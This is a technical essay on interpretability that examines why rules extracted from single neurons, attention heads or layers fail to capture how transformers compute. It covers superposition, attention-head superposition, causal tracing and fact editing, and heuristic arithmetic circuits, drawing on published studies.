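Even with labelled inputs, rules for single neurons are of little use. A neuron that reads 50 inputs has an exact M-of-N rule: "if at least 2 of these 50 inputs are on, the neuron is on". All the weights are equal, so there are no weak links to delete. But the rule covers 1,225 pairs and doesn't show which of them matter to the rest of the network. The useful rule, "if A and B", is represented only jointly by the 100 neurons that read both inputs.

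Combining the rules for each layer doesn't recover the short rule "if A and B" either. Suppose a unit in the next layer averages those 100 neurons and turns on above 0.5. If each active neuron contributes about 1, at least 50 of them have to be on, and each can turn on in 1,225 ways. A single choice of 50 neurons therefore gives 1,225⁵⁰ combinations, or about 10¹⁵⁴. Logical simplification can't reduce these to "if A and B", because the unit would also turn on without A or B if enough other features were active. The short rule is correct only on inputs where few features are active, which is a property of the data and can't be read from the weights.

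A method that learns from examples, such as ECLAIRE, would probably find the short rule, since its examples would have few active inputs. But the rule would leave out how the neurons jointly compute it.

The readings are slightly wrong, and the errors can grow from layer to layer. Hänni and colleagues therefore alternate layers that compute ANDs with layers that only correct errors. This lets a network with *d* neurons per layer imitate a logical circuit with roughly *d*<sup>1.5</sup> gates per layer, for almost all inputs with few active features. Half of the layers in such a network apply no new rule, so a method based on one set of rules per layer would be wrong about those layers. In GPT-2, small changes to the activations often barely affect the output, which is weak evidence of error correction.

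### How many rules fit into a layer

Computing with features takes more room than storing them. A layer can store *d*′ yes-or-no features, few of them active at once, in a number of dimensions that grows only as log *d*′. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved that a network able to compute any task in a certain family of *d*′ ANDs needs a width of at least about

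$$\sqrt{d' \log d'}.$$

The core of the proof is a counting argument. A task is an ordered list of *d*′ pairs of inputs, and the network has to output the AND of each pair in that order. One architecture has to handle every such list by changing only its weights. The same pairs can come in *d*′! orders, and each order needs its own setting of the weights. Three ANDs have six orders, so the weights must hold at least log₂ 6, or about 2.6, bits. A million ANDs need about 18.5 million bits. In a network with a fixed number of layers, *n* × *n* weights per layer and a fixed number of bits per weight, *n*² must therefore grow at least as fast as *d*′ log *d*′. With one layer and four bits per weight, a million ANDs need at least 2,150 neurons, whereas storing a million features takes some multiple of 20 dimensions.

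Adler and Shavit also designed networks that come close to this limit. These networks need a width of about √*d*′ · log *d*′ and make no errors as long as at most two inputs are on. The required width grows exponentially with the number of active inputs allowed.

The lower bound holds even with two inputs on, and it allows the network to be wrong on a fixed share (below half) of the relevant inputs. But the bound on width assumes fixed depth and precision, and it is weaker if the order of the outputs doesn't matter. It also applies to an architecture that must be able to perform every task in the family, so, as Shi and colleagues point out, it does not limit a single specialised network. For example, the all-pairs construction fits many more ANDs into a layer than the formula would allow, because computing every pair is one fixed task and the weights don't have to specify which pairs to compute.

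This is fairly good news for rule extraction. A layer of *n* neurons could store exponentially many features, but it can compute only about *n*²/log *n* arbitrarily chosen ANDs. Ignoring constants, that is about 1.3 million for 4,000 neurons, or more than 300 per neuron, which is far too many for a readable rule about each neuron. If a network computes many more rules than this, there must be some regularity among them, and a regular collection can have a very short description, as "all pairs" does.

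### Does training find shared solutions?

Designed networks show what weights can do, but training may not produce such weights. Much of the debate concerns a toy network that Braun and colleagues introduced in 2025. It has 50 ReLU neurons and 100 inputs, each usually zero and otherwise a random number between −1 and 1. The task is to compute the ReLU of every input. A naive solution gives 50 inputs a neuron each and ignores the others. Ignoring a non-zero input gives an average squared error of 1/6, so the average over all 100 inputs is 0.0833. The trained network had a lower error, which seemed to show that it computed more functions than it had neurons.

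Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found a different explanation. In the original set-up, a random matrix spreads the 100 inputs over a 1,000-dimensional residual stream, in which their directions overlap slightly. A connection that bypasses the neurons then carries a little of every input into every output, and the neurons can lower the loss by undoing this mixing. In effect, the neurons have to fit

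$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + Mx,$$

where the matrix $M$ holds the small mixing weights. When Bhagat and colleagues set $M$ to zero, the network no longer beat the naive solution. A network that they had first trained with the mixing lost its advantage as soon as they continued training without it. The advantage also grew with the size of $M$, up to a point. They did not work out the whole mechanism, and the solution they built by hand from $M$ had a higher loss than the trained network. But the original result is no longer good evidence of computation in superposition.

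Heimersheim, who worked on that critique, later helped find a version of the task that does seem to produce computation in superposition. In *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the bypass, so the target was the ReLU alone. Training with the usual squared error still gave the naive solution, but when they trained on the fourth power of the error, the network computed all 100 functions about equally well.

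The change of loss matters because higher powers penalise large errors more. For example, one network might have an error of 1 on half of its outputs and none on the rest, while another has an error of 0.8 on all of them. The first has a lower average squared error (0.5 against 0.64), but the second has a lower average fourth-power error (0.41 against 0.5). Every exponent above 2 that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried, from 2.5 to 8, led to shared neurons.

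In the resulting network, each input has a code of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to the codes of 10 to 12 inputs. To test whether the codes identify the inputs, the researchers took the activation values that one input produces and placed them on the neurons of another input's code. The strongest output switched to the other input in every pair they tried. They also rebuilt the network from the list of codes and three numbers: one input weight for neurons in the code, one for neurons outside it, and a scale for the output. The rebuilt network had 1.13 times the loss of the trained one, compared with 26 times for the best solution without shared neurons and 56 times for a random network.

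This is close to the goal of rule extraction, because a short description reproduces most of the layer's behaviour and passes a test of its mechanism. However, the description is in terms of codes, and a rule for any single neuron would involve about 11 unrelated inputs. The researchers also knew the 100 inputs in advance, and the task involves no ANDs. Language models are trained with neither of these two losses, so it is unclear which solution they would learn.

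Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained networks on the all-pairs AND task. A typical network had 1,000 neurons for the 4,950 pairs of 100 inputs, with exactly three inputs on at a time. Training produced a different solution from the one Hänni and colleagues designed. Each neuron is connected to every input with one of two weights, typically 0.1 for about three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the others.

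For any pair A and B, the neurons fall into four groups, according to which of two possible weights they have for A and for B. The network adds the groups in which the weights for A and B match and subtracts the groups in which they differ. Newgas gives an example with a bias of 0.05 and no other inputs on. If both A and B are on, only the neurons with two positive weights are active, at 0.25. If one or neither is on, the groups cancel. Multiplying the total by four gives exactly "A and B".

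Under this scheme, every neuron contributes to every output, so the rule for a single neuron is unhelpful. With the weights above and three inputs on, the neuron is active only if none of its 25 negative inputs is on. This rule is simple and its condition holds for about 42% of input combinations, but it doesn't identify any of the ANDs the network computes. Newgas found the same arrangement even when there were enough neurons to give each pair its own. His approximate analysis suggests that when few inputs are on, averaging over many noisy neurons works better than relying on a few neurons with little noise. The usual penalty on large weights also favours spreading the computation across neurons. From about ten active inputs, training began to settle on cruder solutions, such as adding A and B and scaling the result.

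### Finding the rules in the weights

One can sometimes find the rules in trained weights by comparing inputs instead of neurons. The networks that Adler and Shavit designed often compute "A and B" by connecting A and B to the same random set of neurons. The two inputs then have matching weights across the layer, which makes the rule visible. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, 2025) looked for this pattern in networks trained in the ordinary way.

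One of their networks has 16 neurons and 16 inputs, which form eight pairs. Its output should be on if both inputs of any pair are on. Inputs 3 and 11 are a pair, and both have positive weights on six of the neurons that raise the output. One of these six, neuron 4, also responds to three other pairs. Inputs 3 and 4 belong to different pairs and share only two such neurons, so they raise the output much less, and a neuron that lowers the output largely cancels this smaller increase.

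Adler and colleagues then recovered the pairs from the first layer's weights alone. They took the absolute values of the weights and paired each input with the input whose weights correlated most strongly with its own. As long as the network had seen enough training data to perform well, this almost always recovered every pair. So decompositional extraction can succeed even when nearly every neuron is polysemantic, if the method uses patterns across neurons.

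However, these networks didn't need to share neurons, since they had twice as many neurons as rules. In further experiments, each AND had four inputs and the hidden layer had 16, 32 or 64 neurons. Errors appeared once there were about as many ANDs as neurons. At that point, an AND had on average only about two output-raising neurons with positive weights on all four of its inputs, and the networks seemed to have no other way of computing the rules. The trained networks therefore had far less capacity than the designed ones. Adler and colleagues note that ANDs of two inputs leave room for many more rules. Newgas's networks did compute more ANDs than they had neurons, but they used a dense code instead of matching sets of neurons.

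The matching method also needs labelled inputs, which a transformer's feed-forward layers don't have. To compare the weights of "Michael" and "Jordan", one would first have to find the directions that represent them.

### Readable but unused

Finding a combination of neurons that represents "A and B" doesn't show that the network applies a rule about it. Hänni and colleagues proved that a wide enough layer with random weights already makes every such AND readable. A simplified version with weights of +1 or −1 and no bias shows why:

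| Neuron's weights on A and B | Output if only A is on | Output if both are on |
|---|---|---|
| +1 and +1 | 1 | 2 |
| −1 and −1 | 0 | 0 |
| +1 and −1 | 1 | 0 |
| −1 and +1 | 0 | 0 |

We can take the average output of the neurons whose two weights have the same sign and subtract the average output of those whose weights have different signs. The result is 1 if both A and B are on and 0 if only one is. This works for any pair, even though the layer is untrained. Newgas found almost the same combination in his trained networks, and he got similar readouts when he froze the first layer at its random starting values.

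A linear probe can therefore detect "the text mentions a Canadian city and contains Python code" even if the layer represents the two features only separately. An extracted rule that includes this predicate might have high fidelity, although no later layer uses the predicate. Hänni and colleagues suggest that the same effect could explain an earlier finding that probes can read arbitrary XORs of concepts from language models.

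Random weights are also a demanding baseline for reading out features. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, trained small networks with 50 to 400 neurons and twice as many features. They calculated how many features can be on at once before, in the worst case, some feature can't be detected with a linear cutoff. With 400 neurons, the limit was eight features in untrained networks. Training on the fourth power of the error raised it only to ten, and training on squared error lowered it to one.

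Changing the activations and watching the output gives better evidence of whether the network uses a signal. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim did this when they moved one input's activation values to another input's neurons. For a rule about "A and B", the equivalent test would remove the combined signal while leaving the separate signals for A and B in place. If the output stays the same on inputs where A and B are both on, the network does not depend on the combined signal, even if a probe can read it well.

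## Why is a regularity rarely confined to one attention head?

Attention heads look like better units for rules than neurons. A head's attention weights show which earlier tokens it draws on, so a researcher can observe that a head attends from a pronoun to a name and write that down as a rule. But later layers never receive the output of one head on its own. In the notation used earlier, the information that position $j$ contributes to position $i$ is a sum over all the heads $h$ in the layer:

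$$x_j \sum_h a^{h}_{ij}\, W^{h}_{OV}$$

This formula allows several terms to share one operation. If two heads each give a token a weight of 0.5, their combined effect is the same as that of one head that gives the token a weight of 0.5 and whose output-value matrix is the sum of theirs.

Sharing is also useful because each head can copy only a limited amount. If the residual stream has 768 dimensions and each head has 128, a head's output-value matrix has rank at most 128, so the head can pass on at most 128 independent directions. Copying everything about the previous token would take six heads. Many simple operations need fewer than 128 dimensions, though, so one head has room for several unrelated ones.

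### Toy models of attention superposition

In attention superposition, a layer performs more distinct operations than it has heads, with each operation spread over several heads. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, a set of informal research notes, proposed the idea and tested it on skip-trigrams. These are rules of the form "if A appeared earlier and the current token is B, then predict C", such as "keep … in → mind" and "keep … at → bay". A single head that attends back to "keep" can't implement both, because what it copies depends only on "keep". It would raise "mind" and "bay" equally after either preposition. When small one-layer transformers had to learn more of these conflicting skip-trigrams than they had heads, they spread each one over at least two heads.

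The researchers later worked out how a two-head version of the network solves the task, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* describes the algorithm. One head always attends to the current token and raises its usual completion. The other attends to "keep" if it is present, and then adds nothing. If "keep" is absent, it attends to the current token and cancels the output of its partner. With "in" as the current token, the outputs are:

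| Earlier text | Head 0 | Head 1 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains "keep" | raises "mind" | nothing | raises "mind" |
| Doesn't contain "keep" | raises "mind" | lowers "mind" equally | nothing |

The rule for head 0 is "if the current token is 'in', then raise 'mind'". This rule describes the head perfectly, but it is wrong about the network whenever "keep" is absent. The missing condition is in head 1, whose own rule does not include raising "mind".

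Two heads can handle many of these skip-trigrams without error, so the network was not short of heads in the way the researchers had assumed. Anthropic was therefore no longer sure that the example counted as superposition. In trained networks, the heads also divided the skip-trigrams between them instead of each taking one role as in the table.

*An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* describes a task in which the answer depends on two earlier tokens. Each relevant text contains two of the symbols 1 to 4, possibly the same one twice, and each pair has its own correct completion. Of the model's two heads, head 0 learned to attend to 2 if it is present, otherwise to 3, then 4, then 1. Head 1 learned the reverse order.

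Suppose the text contains 3 and 4. Head 0 attends to 3, which implies that there is no 2, so it raises the completions for 3 paired with 1, 3 or 4. Head 1 attends to 4, which implies that there is no 1, so it raises the completions for 4 paired with 2, 3 or 4. Only the completion for 3 and 4 gets support from both heads, so the answer appears only when their outputs are added. But a single head with at least four dimensions can also solve this task, so splitting it between two heads was unnecessary.

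Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) gives the clearest toy case of a real shortage of heads. The researchers defined five operations, each with its own attention pattern and output-value weights, and trained a network to reproduce their combined output with two heads. The network arranged the five operations much like the overlapping directions in Elhage and colleagues' toy models, but only when the output-value weights were sparse. With dense weights, there was usually no sign of superposition. The researchers supplied the five attention patterns and the network learned only how to mix them, so the experiment doesn't show that query-key weights would produce such mixtures.

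A pattern spread across several attention heads is sometimes easy to bring together. *Gated Attention Blocks* trained a modified attention layer to imitate the original, with a penalty that encouraged it to use few heads. On skip-trigrams like those above, the modified layer moved each spread-out pattern into a single head.

### Why more heads hold more relations

*A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (Adler, 2025) gives a reason why transformers need many heads even when each token attends to only one other. In the paper's model, an attention layer has to store which of $m$ items should attend to which, and each item has a $d$-dimensional embedding. When $m$ is larger than $d$, the embeddings overlap, so every item that a head handles adds some interference to that head's attention scores.

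For a head that handles $B$ items and has width $k$, the score of a correct pair grows in proportion to $k$. In the design that Adler analyses, the interference grows roughly as

$$\frac{B}{d}\sqrt{k \log m}.$$

To keep the interference below a fixed share of the signal, $k$ has to grow as $(B/d)^2 \log m$. A head that handles twice as many items therefore needs four times the width. If two heads split the items, each needs only a quarter of the width, which halves the total. With 512 items in 64 dimensions, eight heads need about an eighth of the total width that one head would need.

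Adler trained networks on tasks with exactly one target per item. A single head often failed to reach the required accuracy at any width he tried, while several narrow heads succeeded. The smallest sufficient total width closely followed the predicted $m \log m / d$, and the best number of heads rose with $m/d$. Multiple heads also helped in a full one-layer transformer that used word embeddings from GPT-2. The comparison covers only one family of designs, as Adler notes, so it doesn't prove that every single-head solution is worse.

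In Adler's construction, each relation belongs to exactly one head, which isn't superposition. But someone extracting rules usually wants the regularity the relations share, such as "a first name attends to its surname". That regularity would be spread across all the heads, each covering an arbitrary subset of the names. A rule read from one head would be a list of names with no obvious pattern, much like the rule for a polysemantic neuron.

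### Measuring the spread in trained models

He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, trained a replacement for each attention layer of two language models to predict that layer's output. In Pythia-160M, each replacement has about 6,000 small heads where the original layer has 12. Each small head reads one direction from earlier positions and writes one direction, and only the 64 most active contribute at each token. The small heads are candidates for single operations, which He and colleagues call attention units.

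Many of these units are fairly readable. In Llama 3.1 8B, three units together identify the first number in "36+62=". One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and another to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 meets all three conditions. Three more units identify the second number in the same way.

He and colleagues then traced each unit in Pythia-160M back to the original heads, counting how many heads it takes to account for more than 90% of the unit's output. In their main text, they report that about 25% of units are spread over several heads. The detailed count in their appendix puts that share at about half, with a quarter of units coming mainly from two heads and a quarter from three or more. The 25% figure would match the appendix if it covered only units spread over three or more heads.

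Both figures depend on how the method defines a unit. A unit with 88% of its output from one head counts as spread across heads. The method also splits broad operations into many narrow ones, with separate units for repeating surnames and repeating abbreviations, so a percentage of units isn't a percentage of the model's behaviours. And the units aren't fully independent, because groups of 64 share query-key weights. He and colleagues tried giving units smaller query-key parts of their own, but this made the replacement much less accurate.

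Researchers can also measure spreading by preventing it and comparing the results. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained sparse replacements for an attention layer in an 18-layer transformer. Each learned feature moved information between positions using its own weighted combination of the original heads' attention patterns. When each feature could use only one head, the replacement usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same level of error, and its features more often linked tokens that seemed unrelated. If each feature became a rule, confining rules to single heads would mean applying two to four times as many rules at each token.

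Some features in the unrestricted version attended positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one. A single head can't do this, because its attention weights are never negative and all positions share its output-value matrix. Jermyn and colleagues also found signs of sharing between layers. A dictionary trained jointly on the heads of layers 4 and 10 needed about half as many active entries as separate dictionaries for the two layers.

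### One condition in six heads

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) instead split the weight matrices of a small language model into simple components, few of which are needed on any one input. The model has 67 million weights and four layers of six heads each. Their analysis of attention focuses on layer 1, which is the second layer because the numbering starts at zero.

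Every query and key component in layer 1 has weights in more than one head. This is only weak evidence that the heads share computation, since a component could have weights in a head without affecting what the head does. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore studied how particular pairs of query and key components affect attention.

Query component 316 and key component 329 matter on nearly every token. In several heads, they jointly raise attention to tokens a short distance back. When the researchers removed query component 316, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended to them strongly. Removing any other query component had no distinguishable effect on this attention. Component 316 also interacts with other key components, so removing it doesn't isolate the effect of the pair. But subtracting only the pair's contribution from the attention scores also removed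 the attention to recent tokens.

The heads share this condition but seem to copy different things. Their output-value matrices read from parts of the residual stream that overlap about as much as random ones would, or slightly less. Bushnaq and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that the heads divide up the information about recent tokens, which would fit the limit on how much one head can copy. A rule for one of these heads might state the condition correctly but omit most of what the layer copies.

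Query component 316 also pairs with key component 119, which responds to punctuation, brackets, newlines and some common words such as "the" and "and". This pair directs attention to syntax boundaries, but the range varies by head:

| Head in layer 1 | Attention to syntax boundaries |
|---|---|
| 0 and 5 | A few tokens back |
| 1 | On the current token, if it is a boundary |
| 2 | Slight, and only very recent |
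| 3 | Unclear; perhaps only certain boundaries, usually nearby |
| 4 | Many tokens back |

Someone who wrote a rule for each head would get five or six different rules about punctuation and might not notice that they come from the same pair of components. The joint rule is also more useful. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that knowing the previous boundaries helps the model close brackets or continue a list, and these tasks can require boundaries at any distance.

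They call these operations distributed, and use "attention head superposition" only for layers that spread a set of computations over a smaller number of heads. A rotated code differs from superposition in neurons in a similar way. If a layer spreads two operations over two heads, recombining the heads in a suitable way may separate the operations completely. With five operations in two heads, some interference will remain however the heads are recombined. A component with weights in all six heads could occur in either case, so the results from this model show that operations are spread across heads, but not that there are more operations than heads.

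### Operations that stay in a few heads

Some operations are much more concentrated. The best-known example is induction, which continues a repeated sequence. If "Harry Potter" appeared earlier and the text now reaches "Harry", an induction head attends to the token that followed "Harry" last time and copies it. In Pythia-160M, He and colleagues measured how much each of the 144 heads contributes to induction. One head in layer 5 scored 4.0, and the next highest scored 0.9. The induction features that Jermyn and colleagues found also relied mainly on heads already known to perform induction.

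Even here, the concentration isn't complete. He et al. found a unit that performs induction only for the word "you", split almost equally between the strongest induction head and another head in the same layer.

Attention to the previous token is also concentrated, though less so. In the model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied, head 1 in layer 1 gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token, more than any other head does. Someone looking for a "previous-token head" would find it and could easily stop there, although other heads in the layer also give the previous token substantial attention.

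Nearly all of a more selective operation in the same layer happens in head 3, with a smaller contribution from head 5. Query component 308 responds to linking verbs such as "is" and "seems". It pairs with one key component for the word "it" and another that responds mainly to "there", so the heads attend from "is" back to "it" in "it is". A rule for head 3 would therefore capture most of the operation, including its frequent mistake of attending to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

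A small set of heads can also have backups. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, studied induction in Claude 3.5 Haiku using a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later reaches "Aunt" again. A small set of heads carried the information that led the model to predict "Sally". When the researchers suppressed the feature "name of an aunt or uncle" on "Sally", only in the inputs that determine where these heads attend, the model began to predict generic names for aunts. They had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10% of the model's heads to get this result, but on fewer than half as many when they held the attention patterns of all other heads fixed. They suspect that later heads normally compensate when earlier ones stop attending. If so, removing one head can have little effect even when the rule extracted from it is correct.

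### What a rule for one head leaves out

A rule for one head omits whatever the other heads add, cancel or duplicate. It may also omit much of what the head itself does, especially if the researcher found the head through a narrow task. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) examined several heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku on a broad range of text. Earlier work had found that one of them helps measure line width by attending from one newline to the previous one. The head also attends between the two tokens that make up a year, such as "1" and "776", and between the pieces of long words. The three behaviours form separate clusters in the head's activations, which suggests that they are unrelated operations in the same head.

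When Luger and colleagues tried each year in the same sentence, the head attended strongly only up to 1986. Attention patterns and feature labels had both suggested that the rule for years covers every year from 1000 to 1999.

A rule can also be too narrow because the task used to find it is too narrow. Another head selects the right answer in multiple-choice questions, but the texts that activate it most contain no such questions. It seems to find whatever content is about to be repeated and copy it, in dialogues and sentiment labels as well as in quizzes. Luger and colleagues think this is probably a single operation, but they have no description precise enough to test against every example.

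A similar problem arises within one head when any of several matches can raise the attention score on its own. For a text about Aunt Mary Sue, Kamath and colleagues found two such matches. A feature for "Mary" on the current token matches one for "the token after Mary" on the earlier token, and features for the names of aunts and uncles also match each other. A rule that requires both matches would be too strict, and a rule that includes only one would miss cases where the other is enough.

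The last head in the *HeadVis* study shows why tokens may be the wrong place to look for a rule's condition. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that wrongly list one foreign city among a country's own. In 98% of them, the head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any of the other cities. But the head is also active on many ordinary texts that don't fit this pattern. In one, about a trip to Zambia, it attends from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a". An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to that position from the name of a Zambian charity. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08. A correct rule for this head needs the predicate "this position carries information about Zambia", and we need another rule, for the earlier head, to explain why that predicate is true of the word "a".

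## How is a regularity spread over feed-forward layers and depth?

The head that attends from "Ivory" to "a" works only because an earlier layer has put information about Zambia there. DeepRED's layer-by-layer substitution could handle this dependence, but it works best if each step of a computation happens once, in one layer.

A regularity can be spread across a transformer's layers in four ways. Several mechanisms, none sufficient alone, can add their outputs together. A feature can form gradually over several layers. It can also form once and then stay in the residual stream for many layers. A component can also have a backup that takes over only when that component is removed.

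### Feed-forward layers as memories

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) proposed a view of these layers that looks ideal for rule extraction. They call a neuron's input pattern its key and its output pattern its value. Multiplying a value by the model's final matrix gives a score for every word. One neuron in layer 15 of their model comes close to a complete rule. Its value gives "part" the highest score, and 92% of the 50 text fragments that most activate its key continue with "part", as in "owing in large part".

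Few neurons are this simple. The model had 16 layers of 4,096 neurons, and annotators examined the 25 fragments that most activated each of 160 randomly chosen keys. They found at least one pattern for every key, and an average of 3.6. Keys in the lower layers mostly matched surface patterns, such as fragments ending in "substitutes", while keys in the upper layers more often matched topics, such as television shows. Even in the upper layers, a value's top-ranked word matched the word that followed its key's most activating fragment for only about 3.5% of neurons. This is far above chance (0.0004%), but far too rare for us to read the "then" part of a rule from the value.

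The neurons also act in large groups. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in each layer, or roughly 400 to 2,000. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top predicted word differed from that of every individual neuron.

Something similar happens between layers. When a layer changed which word scored highest in the stream, the new top word was rarely the one the layer itself scored highest. For example, suppose the stream gives three words scores of 5, 4 and 0, and the layer adds 0, 3 and 4. The totals are 5, 7 and 4, so the second word wins although it was the top word in neither the stream nor the layer. Rules that record only each part's top word would miss this outcome, so they need to include how much each part adds to each word's score.

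The key-value view has held up fairly well, and a recent comparison, *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), supports it. Explaining how hundreds of memories combine is harder.

### Looking for the layer that holds a fact

If feed-forward layers are memories, a particular fact might have a particular location. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for it with a method called causal tracing, which runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

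1. The first run is normal. The model predicts "Seattle", and the researchers save its internal activations.
2. In the second run, they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" less likely.
3. The third run has the same noise, but they restore some of the saved activations. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, those activations carry information that the answer depends on.

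In GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts. Restoring the stream at layer 15, on the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. At the same token, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle feed-forward layers recall facts about a subject at the last token of its name, and that attention in later layers copies them to the end of the prompt.

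They tested the idea by editing a single layer. A feed-forward layer's second weight matrix, $W$, turns a vector of neuron activations into the layer's output. To move the Space Needle to Paris, they took the activations $k_*$ that the subject produces and searched for an output $v_*$ that makes the rest of the model answer "Paris". They then replaced $W$ with

$$W' = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*},$$

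where $C$ summarises the activations on ordinary text and helps to limit the effect on other inputs. Multiplying $W'$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$, so the layer now produces the new output for this subject. On one standard test, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. However, ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reached 99.6%, so this success alone says little about where the fact had been.

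In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared tracing and editing on each of 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work best in the layers it identifies. At layer 6, the usual choice for editing GPT-J, the correlation between tracing results and editing success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. Tracing placed many facts in layers 1–3 or 16–20, outside the range that researchers normally edit.

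One reason for caution is that the edits nearly always worked, which left little variation in success for tracing to predict. They achieved 99% of the possible improvement at layer 6 and more than 96% at every other layer tested except the last. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across these experiments, the choice of layer explained an average of 58.5% of the variation in success, and the tracing results added at most 3.2 percentage points.

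The editing formula suggests why an edit can work whether or not the layer held the old fact: $v_*$ only has to outweigh what the other layers contribute. Hase and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that many layers could store a fact and some happen to. An extracted rule therefore needs better support than a successful edit. If changing layer 6 changes the answer, layer 6 can control the answer, but the original rule may have been elsewhere.

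### Answers that add up

The earlier account of factual recall had one mechanism, but later work has found several. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, studied the last position of prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", mainly in Pythia-2.8B. Some heads attend to the subject and raise the scores of words associated with it, such as "Italy" and "Rome". Others attend to the relation and raise the scores of many countries, whatever the subject. Mixed heads do both, and the feed-forward layers raise the scores of many countries without favouring the right one. "Italy" scores highest because both the subject and the relation raise its score.

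No single part of the model contains the rule "if the subject is the Colosseum and the question is about its country, then Italy". A rule for a subject head includes the subject but not the question. For example, one such head raises the score of "basketball" even on the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of". The rule "if the subject is Michael Jordan, then raise 'basketball'" describes this head correctly, although it looks like a mistake when compared with the model's answer. The evidence comes from a small, hand-written set of facts, and the method measures only what each part adds directly to the output scores, so it misses effects that pass through later layers.

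Chughtai and colleagues give a toy example of how adding can replace a logical step. To test whether a number is divisible by 6, a network could add 1 if it is divisible by 2, add 1 if it is divisible by 3, and subtract 1.5. The total is 0.5 for 12 but −0.5 for 4 or 9. It is positive only when the number is divisible by both 2 and 3, so the sum computes an "and". Such a sum is usually hard to turn into a short rule when it has hundreds of unequal contributions instead of two equal ones.

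Arithmetic in language models looks more like the second case. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how Llama 3 8B completes prompts like "226 − 68 =". They replaced the activations of one part of the model at a time with those from another prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", to see which parts affect the answer. A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, and feed-forward layers from about layer 16 onwards produce the answer. Keeping only the important heads and layers, with everything else fixed at its average, preserved 96% of the model's relative score for the correct answer. Keeping only about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the later feed-forward layers was enough to keep this score high.

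Nikankin and colleagues then plotted each neuron's activation against the two numbers in the prompt. Many neurons had recognisable patterns, such as "the first number is even" or "the result is between 150 and 180". To sort them automatically, they compared the prompts that most activated a neuron with the prompts that fit a candidate pattern, and labelled the neuron with that pattern if the overlap exceeded 60%. This labelled 91% of the 3,200 neurons they examined for each operator. They call the collection a "bag of heuristics", meaning many partial rules with no overall procedure.

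A simplified example shows how partial rules can produce an exact answer. One real neuron raises the scores of all results from 150 to 180. Suppose a second neuron does the same for results from 140 to 165, and a third for results ending in 8. All three are active for 226 − 68. If each adds 1, the correct answer, 158, scores 3 and every other number scores at most 2.

Removing all neurons with a particular label lowered accuracy on matching prompts by 29 points on average, from about 95%. Other partial rules still supported the correct answer, and some neurons didn't respond to every prompt that fit their label. Removing neurons from all the rules that applied to a given prompt did far more damage than removing the same number from rules that didn't apply. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 neurons per layer from the applicable rules brought accuracy close to zero.

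These experiments show that the labelled neurons matter where their labels apply. They don't show whether the labels would reproduce the model's answers if they replaced the neurons, and one result suggests they wouldn't. Prompts that the model got wrong had more matching neurons, on average, than prompts it got right. The model got them wrong because the matching neurons contributed slightly less in total to the correct answer. Plain if-then rules leave out the size of these contributions. A rule set that included it would need a weight for each of many conditions, and would start to resemble the layer it was meant to explain.

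### Partial rules on a board

The board game Othello is a cleaner test, because its rules are known. OthelloGPT is an eight-layer transformer that predicts legal moves from the moves so far. A move is legal if it traps a line of the opponent's pieces, and 1,036 patterns of pieces can make some move legal. The interim report *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* describes 610 neurons that each detect, almost perfectly, a group of patterns that make the same move legal. Such neurons in layers 4 to 6 cover 75.2% of the patterns, or 90.6% under looser criteria.

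Each neuron has an exact meaning but a small effect. Removing a pattern neuron in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of the matching move by only 1.5% on average. Removing one in the last layer raised the probability by 15%, so the same kind of predicate counts against the move there. The model learned from random legal moves, so it has to spread its predictions evenly over them, and the report's explanation is that the last layer helps to do this. Someone who extracted a rule from the last layer alone would conclude that a legal pattern makes a move less likely.

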